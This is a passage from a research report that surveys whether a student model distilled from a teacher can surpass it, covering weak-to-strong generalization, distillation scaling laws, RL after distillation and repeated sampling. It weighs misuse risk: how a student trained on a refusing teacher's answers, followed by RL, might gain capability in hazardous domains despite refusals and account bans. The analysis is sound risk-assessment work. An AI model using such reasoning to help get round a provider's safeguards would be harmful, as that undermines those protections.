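The teacher's answers may also help bring out knowledge the student already has from its own pretraining. The best-known experiments on this are in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model teaching a strong one as a stand-in.

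They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to see what it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

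If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student trained on its answers 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 90% (invented numbers), the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that only copied its teacher would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The students consistently beat their teachers. On standard language tasks converted to two-way choices, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded confident predictions. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked in every setting.

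A student can exceed its teacher by a wide margin, but only if it already has the ability. Burns and colleagues state that the weak teacher only needs to elicit the strong model's existing knowledge, not teach it anything new. They also warn that their setup may make elicitation too easy, since the strong model's pretraining data included plenty of human-level work on similar tasks.

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes two parts of the effect. The student corrects some of the teacher's errors, and it generalizes to cases the teacher's labels didn't cover.

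Later theory helps explain when the correction happens. It's easiest to see with squared error. Let $f$ be the truth, $t$ the teacher's labels and $s$ the student, and suppose that the truth is among the functions the student can learn and that any blend of two such functions is also one it can learn. Training picks the learnable function closest to the teacher's labels. Geometry then guarantees that

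$$\lVert s-f\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert t-f\rVert^2 - \lVert s-t\rVert^2$$

In words, the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount by which they disagree. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a version of this, under certain assumptions, for losses that compare probability distributions.

The guaranteed gain is therefore only as large as the student's failure to copy its teacher. If the student can reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, the guaranteed gain is zero. Given enough examples, a large language model can learn to reproduce many mistakes. The same paper recommends against training a strong student too long on a weak teacher's labels, because the student starts to fit the errors.

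A student is less likely to surpass a frontier teacher this way, because an open model rarely has more knowledge than a frontier one, though there could be exceptions in narrow fields. The student might still surpass the teacher as served to users, which withholds some of its knowledge, and that matters for misuse. The student's pretraining may include material that the teacher refuses to discuss, and training on the teacher's harmless answers could make the student better at using that material. This gives no reason to expect the student to surpass the unrestricted teacher.

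### Student size and the amount of data

In practice, students usually finish below their teachers, and the gap grows as the student gets smaller. DeepSeek trained six open models on 800,000 curated answers from DeepSeek-R1, with no RL afterwards. The "vote" column gives the score for the most frequent of 64 answers. GPQA Diamond tests science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
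|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 86.7% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama, 70B | 70.0% | 86.7% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 72.6% | 83.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama, 8B | 50.4% | 80.0% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

With a single attempt each, no student matches the teacher on any of these tests. The vote column could easily be misread as showing otherwise, because five of the six students score higher on AIME with voting than the teacher does with a single attempt. When the teacher also uses voting, no student beats it and only the largest ties with it.

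Epoch AI cites the Qwen results as evidence that distillation has limits, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad capabilities. Its table lists R1 at 37 billion parameters, close to the 32B student's size, but that figure counts only the parameters R1 uses for any one token. R1 has 671 billion in total, about 21 times as many as the student. By total parameters, the student's 72.6% against R1's 79.8% is a small loss for a large reduction in size.

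Reducing the student's size weakens broad skills more than narrow ones, so a small student can be strong in one field and weak almost everywhere else. The 1.5B student scores 28.9% on AIME, about three times the 9.3% scored by GPT-4o, then a leading closed model. On the science questions it scores 33.8%, well below GPT-4o's 49.9%.

These students are small, though, so their results mostly show how much worse a model does when it is shrunk. The largest open models are a different case because Kimi K3 is about four times the size of R1. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested students as large as their teachers or larger. They trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters in many combinations. Students learned from the teacher's full token probabilities on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The score was the loss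 $L$ on unseen text, where lower is better.

They summarise the results in a formula which, with some of its detail folded into a factor $g$, is

$$L_S = L_T + g(L_T, \tilde L_S)\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and the teacher's losses, $N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ is the amount of text it learned from, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss it would have reached by learning from ordinary text without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants. The second term shrinks as the student gets bigger or sees more data, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The term is always positive, so under this formula the student's loss never falls below the teacher's.

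But some students in the experiments outperformed their teacher when the teacher was fairly weak and the student was larger and had a large enough computing budget. The formula fits the results to within about 1%, which suggests that the students' advantage was small. As Busbridge and colleagues gave the larger students still more of the teacher's output, the students' loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. The researchers' explanation is that a larger student can represent everything the teacher does, including its errors, and eventually copies all of it. They don't claim to know why the student was ahead in the first place.

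This agrees with the geometric argument above, in which the student loses its advantage once it can copy the teacher perfectly. It also means that collecting more unfiltered answers from one teacher won't make the student better than that teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher beyond a certain point made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it. They call this the capacity gap and attribute it to a difference in how well the two models learn, which depends only partly on their size. The gap could be one reason why, as Lambert observed, data from a particular teacher sometimes makes a student worse.

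The study measures how well a model predicts web text, not how well it performs tasks. On the harder benchmarks, most of the models scored close to chance. The study is good evidence about the general shape of the relationship, but it is little help in estimating how large the gaps would be in a hazardous domain.

### What the student could already reach

*Solving Without Stopping*, the study of on-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B, reports a different kind of ceiling. The researchers compared each student with both the teacher and an earlier version of itself. They distilled students of three sizes in three ways. In one, the students answered without a separate reasoning phase. In the other two, they reasoned at length after initial fine-tuning, which used short solutions from elsewhere in one case and the teacher's own solutions in the other.

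The tests were two sets of competition problems, AIME 2026 (30 problems) and AMC23 (40), and 200 easier problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. Each student had 48 attempts per competition problem and 32 per easier problem. The scores below are averages over the three tests:

| Training | Student | Own pass@k before | pass@1 after | Share of teacher's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long reasoning (teacher: 59.5%) | 4B | 73.6% | 54.9% | 92% |
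| | 1.7B | 64.6% | 44.0% | 74% |
| | 0.6B | 51.2% | 32.8% | 55% |
| Long reasoning, outside solutions first (teacher: 85.7%) | 4B | 76.8% | 65.1% | 76% |
| | 1.7B | 66.4% | 39.2% | 46% |
| | 0.6B | 59.1% | 29.4% | 34% |
| Long reasoning, teacher's solutions first (teacher: 85.7%) | 4B | 74.8% | 64.9% | 76% |
| | 1.7B | 51.7% | 39.4% | 46% |
| | 0.6B | 39.9% | 26.2% | 31% |

In all 27 comparisons, covering three kinds of training, three model sizes and three tests, the distilled student solved fewer problems on an average attempt than it had solved at least once in many attempts before distillation. Most of the improvement came from problems it had already solved occasionally, and at most an eighth came from problems it had never solved.

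That result is consistent, but the comparison is demanding because a single attempt has to beat the best of 32 or 48. This limit also differs from the teacher's level. Without long reasoning, the 4B and 1.7B students could already solve more of the problems, given enough attempts, than the teacher did in one. They could have passed the teacher without exceeding what they could already solve, yet they ended below the teacher. The imitation argument predicts this, since the training pulled the students towards the teacher and didn't reward correct answers. RL after distillation would add that reward.

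The scores also understate what the smaller students learned, because these students often failed to finish their answers when they reasoned at length. For the 0.6B student that started with outside solutions, the share of attempts with no answer rose from 32.8% to 57.9%. On problems it answered both before and after distillation, its accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points. Part of the gap between this student and the teacher therefore comes from its failure to stop reasoning and give an answer.

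Distillation can widen the range of problems a student is able to solve. Even in this study, the 4B student went from solving 12 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems at least once to solving 21 in the version that started with outside solutions. Kim and colleagues found a similar gain in DeepSeek's 1.5B student. Given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems, while the model it started from solved 56.7% and solved no more when given 512 attempts.

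To find the cause, they trained another student of the same size on correct answers from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, but only to questions that the student had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy on the 500 test problems rose from 60% to 68%, but when given many attempts, it solved no more of them than before. It never solved seven of the 18 hard problems that the original model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts.

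Kim and colleagues conclude that a teacher's reasoning patterns make a student more reliable, and that only new knowledge lets it solve new problems. But DeepSeek's student learned from 800,000 answers and theirs from at most 30,000, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference. If they are right, refusals mainly limit the student's ability to solve new problems, because the knowledge it lacks about a hazardous subject is likely to be what the served teacher refuses to give.

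## Whether reinforcement learning after distillation takes the student past the teacher

Training on a teacher's answers usually leaves the student somewhat below the teacher, because it rewards the student for resembling the teacher, whereas RL rewards it for being correct. Researchers have reported several students that passed their teachers, either after RL or after forms of on-policy distillation that use ideas from RL. Most of the margins are small, the results are in maths and programming, and all the teachers were open models.

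### How RL removes the ceiling

Write $x$ for a task, $y$ for an attempt at it and $\pi$ for the student. Let the reward $r(x,y)$ be 1 if a verifier accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. RL tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

which is the student's average pass@1 on the training tasks. The teacher's probabilities don't appear anywhere in it. The imitation loss is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, whereas $J$ is highest when the student solves every task. If a student has matched a teacher that solves 60% of the tasks, imitation has nothing more to offer it, but RL can still reward it for solving the other 40%.

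In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, typically the student as it was when RL began. The teacher then has an indirect influence, because distillation shaped that starting point. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, build on a standard result for this case. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best possible student multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A student that solved a task with probability $p$ before RL therefore ends up solving it with probability

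$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$ (an invented value), RL raises the student's success rate on a task from 10% to 94%, or from 0.1% to 13%. A weaker penalty raises both results further, toward 100%, so the teacher's level is not a ceiling. But if $p$ is exactly zero, it stays zero. The formula treats each task separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice on one task can make another solvable. The main disagreement about RL, discussed below, is over how often this happens.

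Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, tested a teacher that was worse than its student. On a set of logic puzzles, the student (Qwen3-1.7B) began at 85% and the teacher (Qwen3-0.6B) scored 44%. The student reached 95.0% after RL without a teacher, 91.0% after RL with a constant pull towards the teacher, and 94.6% with a method that limits the teacher's influence according to the reward. The student was ahead from the start, so this isn't a case of a student overtaking its teacher. But the worse teacher lowered the student's final score by only four points with the constant pull, and by 0.4 points with the reward-based limit.

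### What distillation contributes

RL can only reinforce successes that occur. A common method, GRPO, has the model try each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that task. With $G$ independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

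With eight attempts per group, the chance that a group is informative is about 0.8% when the student's success rate per attempt, $p$, is 0.1%, and 57% when $p$ is 10%. Distillation that raises $p$ from 0.1% to 10% therefore makes about seventy times as many groups informative. The teacher's solutions only have to make success common enough for RL to work with, so they don't have to be better than what the student will eventually produce.

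Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Dr. OPD*. Their method uses the reward to decide which of the teacher's token-level corrections the student should follow most closely. It beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 9.7 points in maths for a student that began at 22.6%, but by only 1.8 points for a student of the same size that began at 5.2%. They attribute most of the difference to the second student's lack of successful attempts. That is plausible, but the same student began even lower in programming, at 3.7%, and there the method beat ordinary distillation by 6.4 points. Perhaps the benefit depends on how soon the student starts to succeed during training, since ordinary distillation took this student to 40.2% in programming but only 16.8% in maths.

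Continuing to imitate the teacher during RL can also limit the student's gains. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-4B with an RL-trained teacher twice its size. On-policy distillation improved the student quickly and then levelled off, while RL improved it more slowly but for longer. Over ten maths benchmarks, the student went from 46.3% to 56.0% with distillation alone, 57.4% with RL alone, and 56.4% with an equal mixture of the two. The mixture did worse than RL alone, possibly because imitating the teacher limited what the student gained from RL.

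RL after distillation doesn't guarantee a large improvement either. When the same researchers applied RL to the 1.5B student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, its average score rose from 31.7% to 36.9%, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 19.2% to 21.0%. R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek measured that score under different conditions, but the gap is so large that this hardly affects the comparison.

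### A student trained only on written answers

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade is the most relevant case for a closed teacher, because its students were trained on the text of the teacher's answers, without its token probabilities. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on a large collection of answers. Most of the answers came from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and its update, R1-0528. About 2.8 million were solutions to programming problems.

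They then ran several rounds of RL, each on a different kind of task: pleasing human judges, following instructions, maths, competitive programming and repairing software. The tasks in the RL stage didn't overlap with those in the fine-tuning stage, so the student couldn't collect rewards by reciting the teacher's solutions. These are the pass@1 scores of the larger student:

| Test | After the teacher's answers | After RL | Teacher (R1-0528) |
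|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 66.1 | 77.5 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, easy | 57.7 | 68.9 | 63.9 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, medium | 7.0 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 24.3 | 41.7 | 38.0 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 86.9 | 89.7 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 34.5 | 43.1 | 57.6 |
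| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 76.0 | 77.0 | 85.0 |

After fine-tuning to imitate its teacher, the student was 8.7 points behind it on the first programming test. After RL, the student was 2.7 points ahead, despite having about one forty-eighth as many parameters. That it passed the teacher only after RL supports the explanation above.

A student can pass its teacher in one narrow area and still trail it elsewhere. RL added more than 11 points in competitive programming, where the student led, but only about one point on the science and general knowledge tests, where it remained 8 to 11 points behind. Even within programming, the teacher was still 14.5 points ahead at repairing real software projects. Competitive programming problems are short and self-contained, so a student can become very good at them without knowing much else, whereas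 software repair first requires finding the faulty code in a large project.

The size of the lead is uncertain because the teacher and the student may have had different token limits. The NVIDIA researchers let their own models write up to 64,000 tokens per answer but took the teacher's scores from official reports where they could. The 1.3-point difference on the second programming test could easily disappear under identical conditions, but the 5-point lead on the easy LiveCodeBench Pro problems is more convincing.

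The smaller student also scored close to the teacher, half a point below it on the first programming test, at 74.3%, and 1.8 points above it on the easy LiveCodeBench Pro problems. So the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run.

### Students of teachers that score every token

Most of the other reported cases use on-policy distillation. Besides the studies by Yang and colleagues and by the two groups led by Wang, *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an 8-billion-parameter student that outperformed a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives average maths scores for some of the student-teacher pairs. The studies used different benchmarks and settings, so scores are comparable only within a row.

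| Study | Student and teacher | Student before | Ordinary on-policy distillation | New method | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4B, taught by itself after RL | 15.4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 4B, taught by 30B | 15.4 | 42.6 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| *Dr. OPD* | 4B, taught by itself after RL | 34.1 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 55.2 |
| *Dr. OPD* | 1.7B, taught by 4B | 22.6 | 25.3 | 35.0 | 34.1 |
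| Fang and colleagues | 8B, taught by 30B | 37.0 | 65.7 | 76.1 | 73.8 |
| Fang and colleagues | 4B, taught by 30B | 36.1 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 73.8 |
| *Distilled Reinforcement Learning* | 4B, taught by 8B after RL | 46.3 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |

Yang and colleagues' method, ExOPD, is the easiest to explain mathematically. They show that ordinary on-policy distillation is itself a kind of RL, in which the reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability $q$ and that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then multiply this reward by a factor $\lambda$. The ideal student becomes

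$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; q(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda-1}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the ideal student matches the teacher, so the imitation ceiling still applies. With a larger $\lambda$, the student moves past the teacher in the direction that the teacher differs from the reference model. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and RL raised the teacher's probability of giving the right one from 20% to 60%. If the reference model is the teacher before RL and $\lambda = 1.25$, the ideal student would give the right answer about 70% of the time.

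This method exaggerates the changes that RL made to the teacher. That RL used a task reward, but the student is trained without one. The method would exaggerate a harmful change in the same way. Of the exaggeration factors tested, 1.25 worked best, while 1.5 could make training unstable.

The researchers checked whether their student had improved only because it was trained for longer. When they gave the maths teacher 100 more steps of RL, it improved from 46.0% to 46.9%, still below the 48.0% that the student reached after 50 steps of distillation. They also trained one student from two teachers, one specialised in maths and the other in programming. This student scored 47.7% in maths and 62.0% in programming, ahead of each teacher in its own field (46.0% and 61.2%).

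In the same experiment, the researchers also fine-tuned the student on the two teachers' written answers alone, which is a more informative comparison for a closed teacher. The student finished below both teachers, at 44.3% and 60.8%, so the advantage came from the token probabilities. The second row of the table shows that ExOPD also failed to take a student past a larger teacher.

Fang and colleagues found that much of the training signal in ordinary on-policy distillation concerns style. The teacher and student differed 3.5 times as much on wording and formatting tokens as on mathematical ones. Their method bases the size of each adjustment on how the student's later training had changed it from its pretrained version, and uses the teacher only to select which of those changes to reinforce. Without the teacher, the student's answers shrank to about six tokens and its score fell to zero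 on every benchmark.

The student outscored its teacher on average in one of the five pairings tested. That student, an 8B model, scored 76.1% against the teacher's 73.8% and led on four of six benchmarks. In the other four pairings, the student averaged between 3 and 21 points below its teacher.

There is reason to doubt that this student learned anything beyond its teacher. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long reasoning phase, and Fang and colleagues tested the student without it. In that mode, distillation raised its score from 26.5% to 80.4% on AIME 2024 and from 20.4% to 69.0% on AIME 2025, while the 30B teacher scored 77.1% and 60.0%. But in the Nemotron-Cascade comparison, the original Qwen3-8B scored 76.0% and 67.3% with long reasoning, so it was arguably already ahead of the teacher on AIME 2025.

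The two sets of measurements come from different researchers with different settings, so the match is only approximate. But it suggests that much of the gain came from making an existing ability available in another mode. Fang and colleagues' analysis fits this, since the words that the student's earlier training had made more likely include "suppose", "try" and "strategy", which are typical of exploratory reasoning. The student would still have exceeded the teacher under the test conditions, but that wouldn't be evidence that a student without that existing ability could do the same.

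*Dr. OPD* uses an actual task reward, so it comes closer to RL after distillation. Its 1.7B student passed the 4B teacher in maths by 0.9 points but stayed 4.3 points behind in programming. The maths lead is too small to rely on, because the researchers tested the student every ten training steps on the evaluation benchmarks themselves and reported the best result, which gave it an advantage the teacher didn't have.

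The researchers also prove that, for any positive weights on the teacher's corrections, the loss reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. The reward affects how the student approaches that match. If a student can match its teacher, its lead over the teacher may therefore depend on stopping training early. These students trained for only 50 steps.

In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning*, the reward determines which attempts count as successful, and the teacher's preferences adjust how much credit each token in a successful attempt gets. The 4B student matched its 8B teacher (58.96% against 58.98%). RL alone gave 11 points of the student's 12.6-point improvement, and adding the teacher gave the other 1.6.

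### Whether RL adds ability or makes it more reliable

RL could raise a student's pass@1 by making it more reliable on tasks it already solves occasionally, or by enabling it to solve tasks it never could. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that current RL mostly improves reliability. The paper compares models before and after RL, giving them up to 256 attempts per problem. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the original models matched or beat them with many. RL seems to have made the models favor approaches that usually worked over rarer ones that sometimes solved a hard problem.

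By contrast, DeepSeek's 7B student, which had learned from R1's long written reasoning, solved clearly more problems than the model it started from at every number of attempts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to new knowledge in the teacher's answers. On this view, distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve, and RL makes the student reliable within that range.

Even if this is entirely right, RL can take a student past its teacher. In the earlier study of distillation from Qwen3-8B, the largest student solved more problems in many attempts than the teacher did in one. RL that only made the student reliable on those problems could raise its pass@1 well above the teacher's. But the teacher solved more problems than the student when given as many attempts, so its developer could apply the same RL and end up further ahead. If RL only makes a model more reliable on problems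 it can sometimes solve, the long-run advantage goes to the model that can already solve more problems given many attempts, which is usually the teacher.

Critics have questioned both the measure and the training runs behind Yue and colleagues' conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) summarises several of these replies. Some researchers find that RL improves reasoning when they score the whole attempt and not only its final answer. This matters at high $k$, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning or luck. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing so, at least one of 256 attempts will succeed this way about 92% of the time. A model that has stopped guessing could therefore look less capable than one that still guesses.

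Another reply is that longer and more carefully controlled RL does widen the range of problems a model can solve. A related explanation is that RL narrows a model's answers when rare correct attempts have too little influence on training. If so, the narrowing comes from particular training methods, and better ones might avoid it. The curriculum paper aims to extend a model's range, and judges difficulty by first sampling many attempts to find which problems lie at the edge of the model's abilities.

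Tests with a moderate number of attempts favour RL more than Yue and colleagues' conclusion would suggest. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen3-8B model in several ways, using Qwen3-32B as the teacher where there was one:

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 43.6 | 4.7 | 24.1 |
| The teacher's checked answers | 26.7 | 65.8 | 20.8 | 41.5 |
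| RL alone | 37.7 | 77.8 | 22.8 | 48.5 |
| RL with a constant pull towards the teacher | 42.1 | 86.1 | 27.8 | 65.2 |
| RL with reward-dependent guidance | 47.8 | 85.4 | 31.7 | 66.4 |

RL alone nearly doubled the share of problems the model could solve in 32 attempts, and it did better on this measure than fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers. Adding the teacher to RL raised the share further. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning* reports similar results for Qwen3-4B with 16 attempts. The share of problems solved, averaged over six competitions, rose from 51.5% to 62.2% with distillation and to 66.6% with RL. For DeepSeek's 1.5B student, distillation helped more than RL, but both gains were small.

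These results don't refute Yue and colleagues, whose claim concerns much larger numbers of attempts. A model without RL might catch up somewhere between 32 and 256 attempts, but someone limited to 32 would still find the RL model more capable.

The dispute remained open in mid-2026. The curriculum paper argues that RL can extend a model's range, while *Distilled Reinforcement Learning*, from about the same time, still assumes that RL has little ability to introduce knowledge a model lacks. Both could be right, because a model can learn to combine things it knows into solutions it never produced before without learning any new facts. In maths, that would count as new ability. The Nemotron-Cascade scores are consistent with this, with large gains from RL in programming and almost none on tests of knowledge. A student that lacks important facts in biology or chemistry would therefore probably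 need to get them from a source other than RL.

### How much of this applies to a closed teacher

The on-policy methods require the teacher's token probabilities, which developers of closed models withhold. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method and leave closed teachers to future work. ExOPD works best when it also has a copy of the teacher from before its RL training, which only the teacher's developer would have. So the methods behind most of the reported successes are currently more useful to the developer of a closed model than to an outsider distilling from it.

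Nemotron-Cascade doesn't have this problem, but its students had access to R1's full written reasoning, which closed teachers hide. A student of Claude or GPT would probably begin RL from a lower level, though how much lower is unknown. The formula for $p'$ suggests that the lower start might not matter much on tasks the student can already solve one time in ten. It could matter a great deal on tasks the student would solve occasionally if it had learned from full reasoning, but never solves without it.

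It is also uncertain whether these results would hold at larger scale. The students in these studies have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and only the NVIDIA researchers used a very large teacher. A well-funded developer could start with an open model a hundred times bigger, which would know more and succeed more often from the start. But its teacher would also be far stronger and would already have had extensive RL. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

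The choice of subjects favours the student, since maths and programming have quick automatic checks, which biology and chemistry mostly lack. Where such checks exist, the RL stage doesn't need the teacher, so the teacher's refusals and its provider's account bans can hinder distillation but not RL. The student's developer still needs suitable tasks and a lot of computing power.

Specialisation may help an open student more than distillation itself does. A closed model has to be good at many things, whereas someone with an open model can spend the whole RL budget on one. On the logic puzzles that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used, Qwen3-1.7B reached 95% after RL without a teacher, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (81%) and about level with OpenAI's closed o3-mini (94%). In competitive programming, the 14B Nemotron-Cascade model outscored two closed models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's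 o4-mini at its medium setting. These results show that a small open model can match a much larger one on a narrow, checkable skill after a lot of training on it. They don't show a student passing its teacher, because none of the larger models had taught the smaller one that matched or beat it.

Experiments compare the student with a fixed teacher, but a company can keep improving its models. In *Dr. OPD*, the 1.7B student narrowly beat a version of Qwen3-4B that scored 34.1% in maths. After RL, the same 4B model scored 55.2%, more than 20 points above the student. Further RL doesn't always help this much, and Yang and colleagues' teacher gained only 0.9 points, but a developer can also change its methods or start from a better model. If the developer keeps training its own model for the same tasks, the student's owner would have to improve the student faster to stay ahead. This is less of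 an obstacle in a hazardous domain if the developer deliberately holds back such training and the student's owner does not.

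## Whether repeated sampling, voting and tools take the student past the teacher

An operator can improve a student's results without further training by letting it try a task many times, taking a vote over its answers, or connecting it to tools such as a search engine. Any of these can raise the student above a teacher that answers once from memory, but the teacher can use them too and usually gains at least as much.

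### Repeated sampling with a verifier

Repeated sampling works best with a verifier, because many attempts only help if someone can pick out the successes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested it with a weak open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with automatic tests. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

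In most of their experiments, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar amount to the score until it neared 100%. Brown and colleagues approximate most of the curves with

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp(a\,k^{b})$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. Within a family of models, the curves of weak and strong models had nearly the same shape, but the weaker model needed several times as many attempts to reach the same score. If this also holds for a student and its teacher, a student that needs twenty attempts to match one of the teacher's would need about 200 to match ten.

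*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that extra attempts on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, helped more when a model had been trained with more computing power. If this pattern holds, a student trained with less computing power than its teacher would fall further behind as both made more attempts.

Repeated sampling also stops helping when successes are too rare to appear. Gemma-2B, a small open model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000 attempts. The Pythia models, another family of open models, solved none in 10,000 attempts.

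### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a student and its teacher face 100 tasks and a perfect verifier. The student solves 50 of the tasks with probability 0.2 per attempt and never solves the rest. The teacher solves 70 with probability 0.6 and never solves the rest. With $k$ independent attempts at each task, the expected scores are $50(1-0.8^k)$ and $70(1-0.4^k)$:

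| Attempts per task | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 58.8% |
| 5 | 33.6% | 69.3% |
| 10 | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 70.0% |

With ten attempts, the student beats the teacher's single attempt by 44.6% to 42%. But the teacher reaches 58.8% with two attempts and 70% with ten. The student can't match even the two-attempt score, however many attempts it gets, because it can never solve more than 50 tasks.

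More generally, if the teacher is at least as likely as the student to solve each task, the student can't score higher with the same number of attempts. With very many attempts, each model's score depends only on how many tasks it can ever solve, so the student can score higher only if it solves some tasks that the teacher can't. Suppose RL had increased the number of tasks the student can solve to 80, still with probability 0.2 each. The student would score 16% on one attempt, compared with the teacher's 42%, but 71.4% on ten attempts, compared with the teacher's 70%.

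In practice, nobody can be sure that a model never solves a task. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a test with a fixed number of attempts per task can't determine the score for a larger number of attempts, however many tasks it includes. If the student solves a task once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. If the student solved the other 50 tasks with probability 0.005 per attempt instead of zero, ten attempts at each would add only about two tasks to its score, but a thousand would solve nearly all of them. The same could be true of the teacher's 30 unsolved tasks.

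Still, *CurveShift* (2026) finds that giving older models ten attempts at hard problems does not close the gap with newer ones, and attributes this to systematic failures rather than bad luck. The result covers only ten attempts, so it doesn't rule out a larger gain from hundreds.

### When wrong answers pass the check

Many verifiers are imperfect. For example, a program can pass its tests and still contain a bug. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled many programs from each of several models, kept those that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and ran them against a much larger hidden set. Weaker models' passing programs failed the larger set more often. Some models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt no matter how many programs were sampled, because even their passing programs were correct less often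 than GPT-4o's first attempts.

A small change to the example has the same effect. Suppose that in 10% of its attempts at any task, the student produces a wrong solution that passes the check. If its owner keeps the first solution that passes, the share of correct ones among the 50 tasks it can solve is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.1} \approx 67\%$$

With ten attempts per task, the owner gets about 32 correct solutions and 49 wrong ones that look correct. The student no longer beats the teacher's single attempt, and unlimited attempts would add only one more correct solution.

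When Stroebl and colleagues also counted each wrong solution as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero. In a hazardous domain, a test of whether an attempt gained access to a computer probably accepts few failed attempts, while a model that grades biology answers is likely to accept more wrong answers.

### Voting without a verifier

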